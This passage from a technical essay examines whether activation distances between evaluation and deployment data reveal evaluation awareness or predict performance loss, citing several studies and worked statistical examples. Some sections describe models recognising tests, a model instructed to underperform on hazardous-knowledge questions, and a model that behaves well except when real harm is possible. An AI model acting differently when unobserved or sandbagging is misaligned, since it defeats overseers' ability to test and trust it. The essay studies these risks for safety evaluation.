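7. Report the mean term, the covariance term and the ratio of total variances. Beside them, give the same quantities for two deployment samples of the same sizes.
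8. Run a permutation test that moves related inputs together. For several layers, express each distance as a number of standard deviations above its reshuffled average, and compare the largest value with the largest in each reshuffle.

Results can depend heavily on token position. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes predicted when a model would emit a marker. The probes worked best just before the model began to reason, where the strongest had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Deeper into the reasoning, scores were near chance on two benchmarks, including WildChat. Directions from contrasting prompts did worse, with medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One reached 0.931 on a single benchmark but was below chance on WildChat. A distance measured at one position on one benchmark could be just as unrepresentative of other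 positions and benchmarks.

In a hypothetical example, suppose that each sample has 2,000 inputs and that the deployment data have variance 1 along each of 50 independent directions. By chance alone, the mean term would average 0.05 and the covariance term 0.64. If the analyst observes 0.35 and 2.64, subtracting these averages leaves about 0.30 and 2.00. Their sum, 2.30, is 4.6% of the total deployment variance of 50, and the covariance term contributes 87% of that sum.

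A covariance term of 2.00 would result if the evaluation data had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, or 1.2 in every direction. The ratio of total variances would be 0.64 in the first case and 1.44 in the second. If the ratio is close to 1, the difference lies mainly in the correlations or in changes of spread that cancel out. The analyst can then use Lee and Kim's directional distances to find the directions involved and read the prompts at their extremes.

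### Before there is any deployment data

Developers need this comparison before release, when the new model has no deployment data. They can feed it conversations with an earlier model in a closed environment and record the new model's activations. The inputs are then recent conversations instead of unknown future ones, but the activations still come from the model that is about to be released.

Williams and colleagues' forecasts of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent production data and 2.44 when based on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. This is evidence that recent inputs are useful. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Public data are therefore a weak substitute for production data, but outside researchers can use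 them.

Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay, because the original files and services may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of other tool calls and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared simulated continuations with real ones and picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these resources. That is close to the ideal of 50%, though a different judge might notice other discrepancies.

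Replayed conversations can also differ from those a new model will have in deployment. The production data that Williams and colleagues used excluded business accounts, developers' direct use of the model and conversations with attached files. In a long conversation, later messages depend on the earlier model's answers. People may also use a more capable model for tasks they would never have given to its predecessor. An analyst can estimate ordinary drift by measuring the distance between traffic from successive past releases, but this estimate doesn't account for an abrupt change in use.

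Developers have to keep tests of an untrusted model safe, so the model cannot do serious damage in them, but a useful model must have some power to affect the world once it is deployed. This difference between testing and deployment may be impossible to remove. A model that could recognise real opportunities to do harm might behave well everywhere else. If earlier models never had the power to do such harm, earlier traffic would contain no examples of those opportunities.

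### Why a distance does not show awareness

Suppose all test prompts are in English and all deployment prompts are in French. The activations will differ, and the distance may be large, but this doesn't show that the model represents the English prompts as tests. The same holds for differences in format, length or topic. A full-covariance distance measures how much activations differ, but not what the difference represents or whether the model uses it.

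Linear probes have the same limitation. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, note that a probe's accuracy shows only that the activations contain decodable information. When they asked small models to classify prompts and explain their answers, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. For models near 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and the models more often recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. These stated reasons may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

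Heidari and colleagues checked whether prompts with test-like activations also led models to write that they were being tested. They sampled three responses from each model to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. At least 93.9% of every model's responses contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the strength of these signs stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, and in most models it was about the same as for random directions. The correlation is weak partly because so few responses showed any sign of awareness. But models may also recognise a test without writing about it. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat spontaneous remarks as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to identify tests when asked as something closer to an upper bound.

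Intervening on the activations gives better evidence that a model uses a direction. Heidari and colleagues added the probe direction to the activations of four models as the models wrote. Three of them mentioned testing more often when pushed towards the test-like side. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, but this does not show that it does so under normal conditions. Nguyen and colleagues instructed a model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding their probe directions to the activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in deployment recovered 83%.

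How confident a model could be that it is in a test also depends on how common tests are. The classifier in Williams and colleagues' study flagged 5.38% of production conversations and nearly all traditional tests. If one in 1,000 conversations is a test, only about 2% of flagged conversations are tests. A distance between the two data sets does not change with the proportion of conversations that are tests.

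Evaluation awareness also has no predictable effect on behaviour. Nayan and colleagues added different framings to 200 harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points.

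## Whether a larger distance goes with worse performance

An evaluator who finds a large distance between evaluation and deployment data will want to know whether the system performs worse in deployment. Researchers have compared distance with performance for chatbot prompts, AI-written text and corrupted photographs. Larger distances went with worse performance for the photographs and for prompts from later periods. For AI-written text, they went with slightly better performance, though the evidence for this is weak.

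### Prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum tested how well language models fine-tuned on some WildChat prompts handle others. They took the first prompt and response from each of 479,000 English conversations and grouped them by time, type of user and place. The 12 time periods, which they call months, contain equal numbers of prompts. The eight user groups differ in how early people joined and how many prompts they sent per day. The nine places include California, Paris and Tokyo.

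Each of their 192 settings pairs a training set with target prompts from a later month, another user group or another place. They trained three base models on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. In each setting, they compared 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 target prompts using four measures, none of which is a full-covariance distance. The measures include BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and perplexity, which reflects how badly a model trained on the training prompts predicts the target prompts. They also include the Δ-score, which is the probability that a random target prompt is more typical of the training prompts than a random training prompt is, so it is 0.5 when nothing has shifted.

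The fourth measure, MAUVE, needs more explanation. Pillutla and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to compare machine-written with human-written text. Seegmiller and Preum represent each prompt by the average of its final-layer activations. They then apply MAUVE, which works as follows:

1. Divide the space of these vectors into cells, and count the share of each data set in each cell. Call the two lists of shares P and Q.
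2. Form a mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for each λ between 0 and 1, and compute the KL divergences of P from R and of Q from R.
3. Turn each divergence K into exp(−cK), where c is a constant, usually 5. Plot the two resulting numbers against each other for every λ, and take the area under the curve.

The area is 1 if the shares are identical and about 0.004 if no cell contains prompts from both sets. Suppose there are only two cells, and the training prompts split 50–50 between them while the target prompts split 90–10. At λ = ½ the mixture is 70–30, the divergences are 0.087 and 0.116, and the point on the curve is (0.65, 0.56). The area under the whole curve is about 0.67.

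MAUVE makes no Gaussian assumption, and it can detect a change in correlation if the cells are small enough, as the four quadrants would be for the opposite-correlation pair. But it has no separate mean and covariance terms, and it does not account for how far apart the cells are, so once two data sets share almost no cells, moving them farther apart hardly changes the score.

### The order of the distances and the order of the losses

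To measure performance in each setting, Seegmiller and Preum trained a second model, which they call the oracle, on data from the target month, group or place. Both models answered 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of comparisons the oracle won. In the table, a higher value on any of the three similarity measures means a smaller shift.

| Kind of shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to the oracle | Won against the oracle |
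|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – |

As the lag between the training data and the target month grows, the average MAUVE falls, indicating a larger shift, and the average loss rate rises. A similar pattern may hold across places. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually close, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's, compared with an average of 88% across places.

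A larger distance does not reliably go with worse performance when the comparison is between different kinds of shift. By all four measures, including perplexity, user groups were closer together than months, yet models lost about twice as often when the user group changed. The Tokyo and California prompts were about as close as the average pair in the time comparison, but the loss rate was 33 points higher. An evaluator who used the time comparison to predict the loss rate at a MAUVE of 0.54 would have greatly underestimated it for a change of place.

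Part of the explanation is how the training sets differ. For example, if the target is month 5 and the tested model trained on months 0 to 2, the oracle trained on months 0 to 5. About half of the oracle's data then came from the same months as the tested model's, and only about a sixth came from month 5. For user groups and places, all of the oracle's data came from the target and none of the tested model's did, so the oracle had a much bigger advantage in those comparisons. MAUVE does not reflect this, because it compares the target only with the tested model's training data. An oracle trained on month 5 alone would have made the comparison fairer.

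Some oracles may also have had an unintended advantage because they trained on near copies of their evaluation prompts. High-volume users often reused a template with small changes. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates and kept the evaluation prompts out of the oracle's training data, but both sets of data came from the same group of users.

Differences in the general quality of the groups' training data can be ruled out as an explanation. The settings include every pair of user groups in both directions, so if one group's data were better in general, a model trained on them would beat many of the oracles. But the average win rate is only 2%.

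### What a loss rate measures

Seegmiller and Preum summarise their results as a 73% average loss, which is the average of the loss rates for the three kinds of shift. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. A model that gives good answers will still lose most comparisons if the oracle's answers are consistently a little better.

Loss rates also level off when the differences become large. Suppose the gap in quality between the two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt and follows a Gaussian distribution. If its mean is two standard deviations in the oracle's favour, the oracle wins 97.7% of comparisons. Doubling the mean gap raises this to 99.997%. This ceiling may be one reason why user groups and places have nearly the same loss rate despite very different MAUVE scores. Ignoring ties, the oracle won 98% of comparisons between user groups and 99% of those between places, but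 only 54% of those over time.

Much of the variation between time settings could be due to chance. With 100 prompts and a true loss rate of 44%, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the same as Seegmiller and Preum report across the time settings. The evidence for a relation between lag and loss therefore depends on averages over many settings, and a distance could not have accurately predicted the loss in a single setting.

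They measured the shift between 72 pairs of random samples as a baseline, but did not report a loss rate for models trained on such samples. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 87% comes from the change of user group and how much from the procedure. The procedure alone probably does not favour the oracle strongly, since the two models were nearly even in the time comparison.

A Fréchet distance might have ranked the settings better or worse than MAUVE. An analyst could calculate it from the activation vectors, but with 1,000 prompts per set would first have to reduce the vectors to a few directions.

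### Detectors of AI-written text

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, correlated a Fréchet distance with a change in performance. They trained five detectors to tell ChatGPT's answers from people's, using the HC3 collection, and then applied them without retraining to 200 answers from each of five other language models. They measured the change as the fall in AUROC, which is positive when a detector separated the new model's text from human text less well than it had separated ChatGPT's.

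To measure how far each new model's texts were from ChatGPT's, they turned each text into a vector with the language model DeBERTa, reduced the vectors to 64 dimensions and fitted a Gaussian to each model's texts. If distance made detection harder, it would correlate positively with the fall in AUROC. The Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, was −0.369 (p = 0.070), so greater distance tended to go with smaller falls.

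The results for the detector built on BERT show the pattern.

| Model that wrote the text | Fréchet distance from ChatGPT | KL divergence | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 2.02 | 0.023 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.68 | 1.11 | −0.003 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.006 |

The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT by both measures but caused the largest falls in performance. The farthest model was TinyLlama by the Fréchet distance and Llama-3.1-8B by KL divergence.

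Baidya and colleagues report separate correlations for "Wasserstein-2" and "Fréchet" and treat the second as a check on the first. The correlations agree to three decimal places on both collections they used, but this adds no evidence, because the second distance is the square of the first. TinyLlama's distances, for instance, are 0.934 and 0.872, and 0.934² = 0.872. Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so the Spearman correlation and its p-value stay the same. The two formulas look different only because the second uses Dowson and Landau's version of the covariance term.

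The negative correlation is weak evidence. Its p-value is consistent with a sample of 25, one for each combination of detector and model, but only five of the distances are distinct, each repeated five times. The 25 results are not independent, since a model that is easy for one detector is likely to be easy for others. With only five independent points, even a rank correlation of −0.9 would have a p-value of 0.08. On a second collection, ELI5, the correlation was −0.322 (p = 0.117). KL divergence gave −0.443 (p = 0.027) on ELI5, but that p-value is also too small because the distances are repeated in the same way.

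The direction of the relation also depends on the detector. The AUROC of the DeBERTa-based detector rose for all four models in the published table, and each increase in distance went with a smaller rise.

The KL values on HC3, which range from 0.47 to 2.02, are lower than plain Gaussian fits should give. With 200 texts and 64 directions, sampling error alone should add about 5 to the KL divergence between two such fits. The fits probably included regularisation, such as shrinkage, which would affect the distances by an unknown amount.

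Baidya and colleagues suggest that models close to ChatGPT confuse the detectors, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because a detector trained on ChatGPT's text should detect similar text easily. The direction of the difference probably matters. Suppose that a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1 for every source, with a mean of 0 for human text and 3 for ChatGPT's. The AUROC for ChatGPT's text is then 0.983. A model whose scores average 5 is at a squared distance of 4 from ChatGPT, but its AUROC is higher, at 0.9998, because its text is even less like human text. A model whose scores average 2 is at a squared distance of only 1, and its AUROC falls to 0.921. A distance from ChatGPT has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model's text is closer to human text than ChatGPT's is or further from it.

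The distance also left out the human-written answers in the test. Baidya and colleagues report that the DeBERTa-based detector had an AUROC above 0.9 on HC3, but between 0.50 and 0.61 for every model when the questions came from ELI5. Changing the questions changed both the human and the machine-written answers, and it affected this detector far more than changing the model that wrote the text.

### Corrupted photographs

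Schneider and colleagues found the closest relation between distance and error in their 2020 study of image classifiers. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths. They compared error with the standardised version of their diagonal distance, which leaves out correlations, averaged over the layers of ResNet-50, a standard classifier.

Within each of four families of corruption, the classifier's error rate rose almost in a straight line with the distance. To test whether the distance could predict the error rate, the researchers fitted a line relating the two across the five strengths of one corruption in each family, then used it to predict the error rate on the family's other corruptions. The last column gives the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual error rates, in percentage points.

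| Family | Error rate on the line at distance 1 | Actual average error rate | Predicted average error rate | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 26% | 73.3% | 69.7% | 5.8 |
| Digital (such as pixelation) | 44% | 54.4% | 52.0% | 7.0 |
| Blur | 37% | 64.9% | 54.5% | 11.0 |
| Weather | 32% | 53.9% | 42.9% | 11.2 |

Predictions that are off by 6 to 11 points are useful when the method needs no labels from the new corruption. But the average predicted error rate was too low in every family, so an evaluator would have expected the classifier to do better than it did. The same distance also corresponds to an error rate of 26% for noise and 44% for digital corruptions so, as with the WildChat prompts, a relation learned from one kind of shift does not hold for another.

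Schneider and colleagues also tested whether the shift in activation means and variances causes errors. ResNet-50 rescales its activations at many points, using means and variances recorded during training. The researchers replaced these with the means and variances for the corrupted images and changed nothing else. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. This is strong evidence that the shift caused some of the errors, which a correlation alone could not show.

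They conclude that such differences explain most of the decline. For the standard ResNet-50, however, the replacement removed only 31% of the increase in error. The error rate rose 36.9 points, from 23.9% on clean images to 60.8% on corrupted ones, and the replacement removed 11.5 of those points. The rest may come from correlations, other changes in the shape of the distributions, or information that the corruption destroyed.

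The replacement hardly helped on other test sets. The error rate stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them. The error rate fell only from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Matching the means and variances does little to reduce errors when the classifier relies on features that no longer identify the object.

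The benefit also almost disappeared when Schneider and colleagues shuffled all kinds and strengths of corruption together. The replacement then lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Pooled means and variances describe the mixture but may not fit any one corruption in it. Deployment data usually mix many kinds of use, so a single distance for all of them may predict performance poorly for each. Computing a separate distance for each product or type of task would avoid some of this problem, if there is enough data.

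### When a distance limits the change in loss

In some circumstances a distance does guarantee that performance cannot change by much. Suppose that the loss on an input depends only on its activation x, through the same function f in both data sets. Suppose also that f varies smoothly, in the sense that moving the activation by a distance r changes the loss by at most L × r. For any pairing of evaluation points X with deployment points Y,

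|average f(X) − average f(Y)| ≤ L × E|X − Y| ≤ L × √(E|X − Y|²)

The left side does not depend on the pairing, so we can choose the pairing with the smallest mean squared distance. The change in average loss is then at most L times the unsquared 2-Wasserstein distance. If the opposite-correlation pair is Gaussian, that distance is √2.26 ≈ 1.50, so with L = 0.1 the average loss can change by at most 0.15.

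In *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Such a model estimates the score, the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. If the deployment distribution may lie anywhere within a 2-Wasserstein distance ε of the training distribution, the shift can add an error proportional to ε² to the estimate. They also show that, for small shifts from a simple reference distribution, no method can avoid an error of this order in the worst case. More training data reduces the error in learning the original distribution but not the error due to the shift. Because these results concern the worst case, a developer cannot use them to predict how much harm a particular shift of size ε will do.

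Both guarantees require the true Wasserstein distance. Gelbrich proved that the Gaussian formula gives only a lower bound on that distance, so it may be too small to limit the change in loss. In the earlier comparison of a standard normal variable with one that is +1 or −1, the Fréchet distance is 0. Yet if the loss is |x|, for which L = 1, the average loss is 0.80 for the normal variable and 1 for the other. A bound based on the Fréchet distance would wrongly rule out this change.

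Means and covariances alone give a valid but loose bound on the change in loss. If the points are paired at random, the mean squared distance between paired points is |m_X − m_Y|² + tr A + tr B, and the true squared Wasserstein distance cannot exceed this. For the opposite-correlation pair, the square root of this sum is 2, so a loss with L = 0.1 could change by at most 0.2 whatever the shapes of the distributions. Even if the two means and covariances agree exactly, the bound is still L√(2 tr A), which is 0 only when the data do not vary.

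Smoothness is also a strong requirement. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 when a risk score passes 3 has no finite L. If every score moved from 2.999 to 3.001, the squared distance would be only 0.000004, but the harm rate would rise from 0 to 100%. The probability that a model responds harmfully may vary more gradually with its activations, but we can't determine the largest possible slope from a sample. The steepest slope between observed points gives only a lower bound on L.

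### Linear and quadratic losses

For some losses, the effect of a change in covariance can be calculated exactly. A linear loss, for example, is a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates, so its average depends only on their means. If the evaluation and deployment data have the same means, they have the same average loss, even if their variances and correlations differ. This holds for distributions of any shape.

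A quadratic loss xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix of weights, includes squares and products of the coordinates. If both means are 0, its average rises by

tr(Q(B − A))

when the covariance matrix changes from A to B. This too holds for any shape of distribution. The table applies both results to the pair with correlations +0.9 and −0.9.

| Loss | Average in evaluation | Average in deployment |
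|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁² + x₂² | 2 | 2 |
| (x₁ − x₂)²/2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| (x₁ + x₂)²/2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The Fréchet distance is 2.26 in every row, but the average loss stays the same, rises by 1.8 or falls by 1.8. The change depends on Q, and therefore on how the system uses the two coordinates. An average can also mislead. In the first row, the average of x₁ − x₂ does not change, but a harm that occurs only when this difference is large becomes far more common, as in the earlier example of technical requests in casual language.

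For quadratic losses, unlike other smooth losses, the Fréchet distance does give a guarantee. Let q be the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q and F the Fréchet distance. The difference between the losses at x and y is (x − y)ᵀQ(x + y). Averaging this over the cheapest pairing of two Gaussians with means of 0 shows that the change in average loss is at most

q × √F × (√(tr A) + √(tr B))

The bound also applies to non-Gaussian data, because the average of a quadratic loss depends only on means and covariances. For the last two rows of the table, q is 1 and the bound is 1.50 × 2.83 = 4.25, while the actual change is 1.8. A small Fréchet distance therefore rules out a large change in the average quadratic loss, but a large distance does not imply one.

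Here too, the distance does not show whether the spread of the data grew or shrank. The covariance term is the same whether the standard deviation of a coordinate goes from 1 to 1.5 or from 1 to 0.5, but the average of a loss x² rises by 1.25 in the first case and falls by 0.75 in the second. Across a set of deployments, some wider than the test data and some narrower, the correlation between distance and loss could therefore be positive, negative or close to 0. The ratio of total variances would separate the wider deployments from the narrower ones.

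### Checking the relation for a particular system

Developers with records of past deployments can measure the relation between distance and failure rate for their own system instead of using one from another study. They need the distance from the evaluation data and the failure rate for many shifts, such as a new month, product or group of users. They should plot each kind of shift separately, because the relation may hold over time but fail between products. To test whether the relation predicts failure rates under a new kind of shift, they can fit it to some kinds and apply it to one they left out.

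To detect a true correlation of 0.5 between distance and worse performance with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 29 independent shifts. For a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 85. Testing several models on the same five deployments does not give many more than five independent shifts.

If people can label deployment transcripts, measuring failures directly may take less work. With 1,000 independently sampled transcripts and a failure rate of 2%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. The distance is more useful when labels are expensive or when failures are too rare to measure with a sample of that size. But when failures are that rare, it is also hard to establish that the distance correlates with the failure rate.
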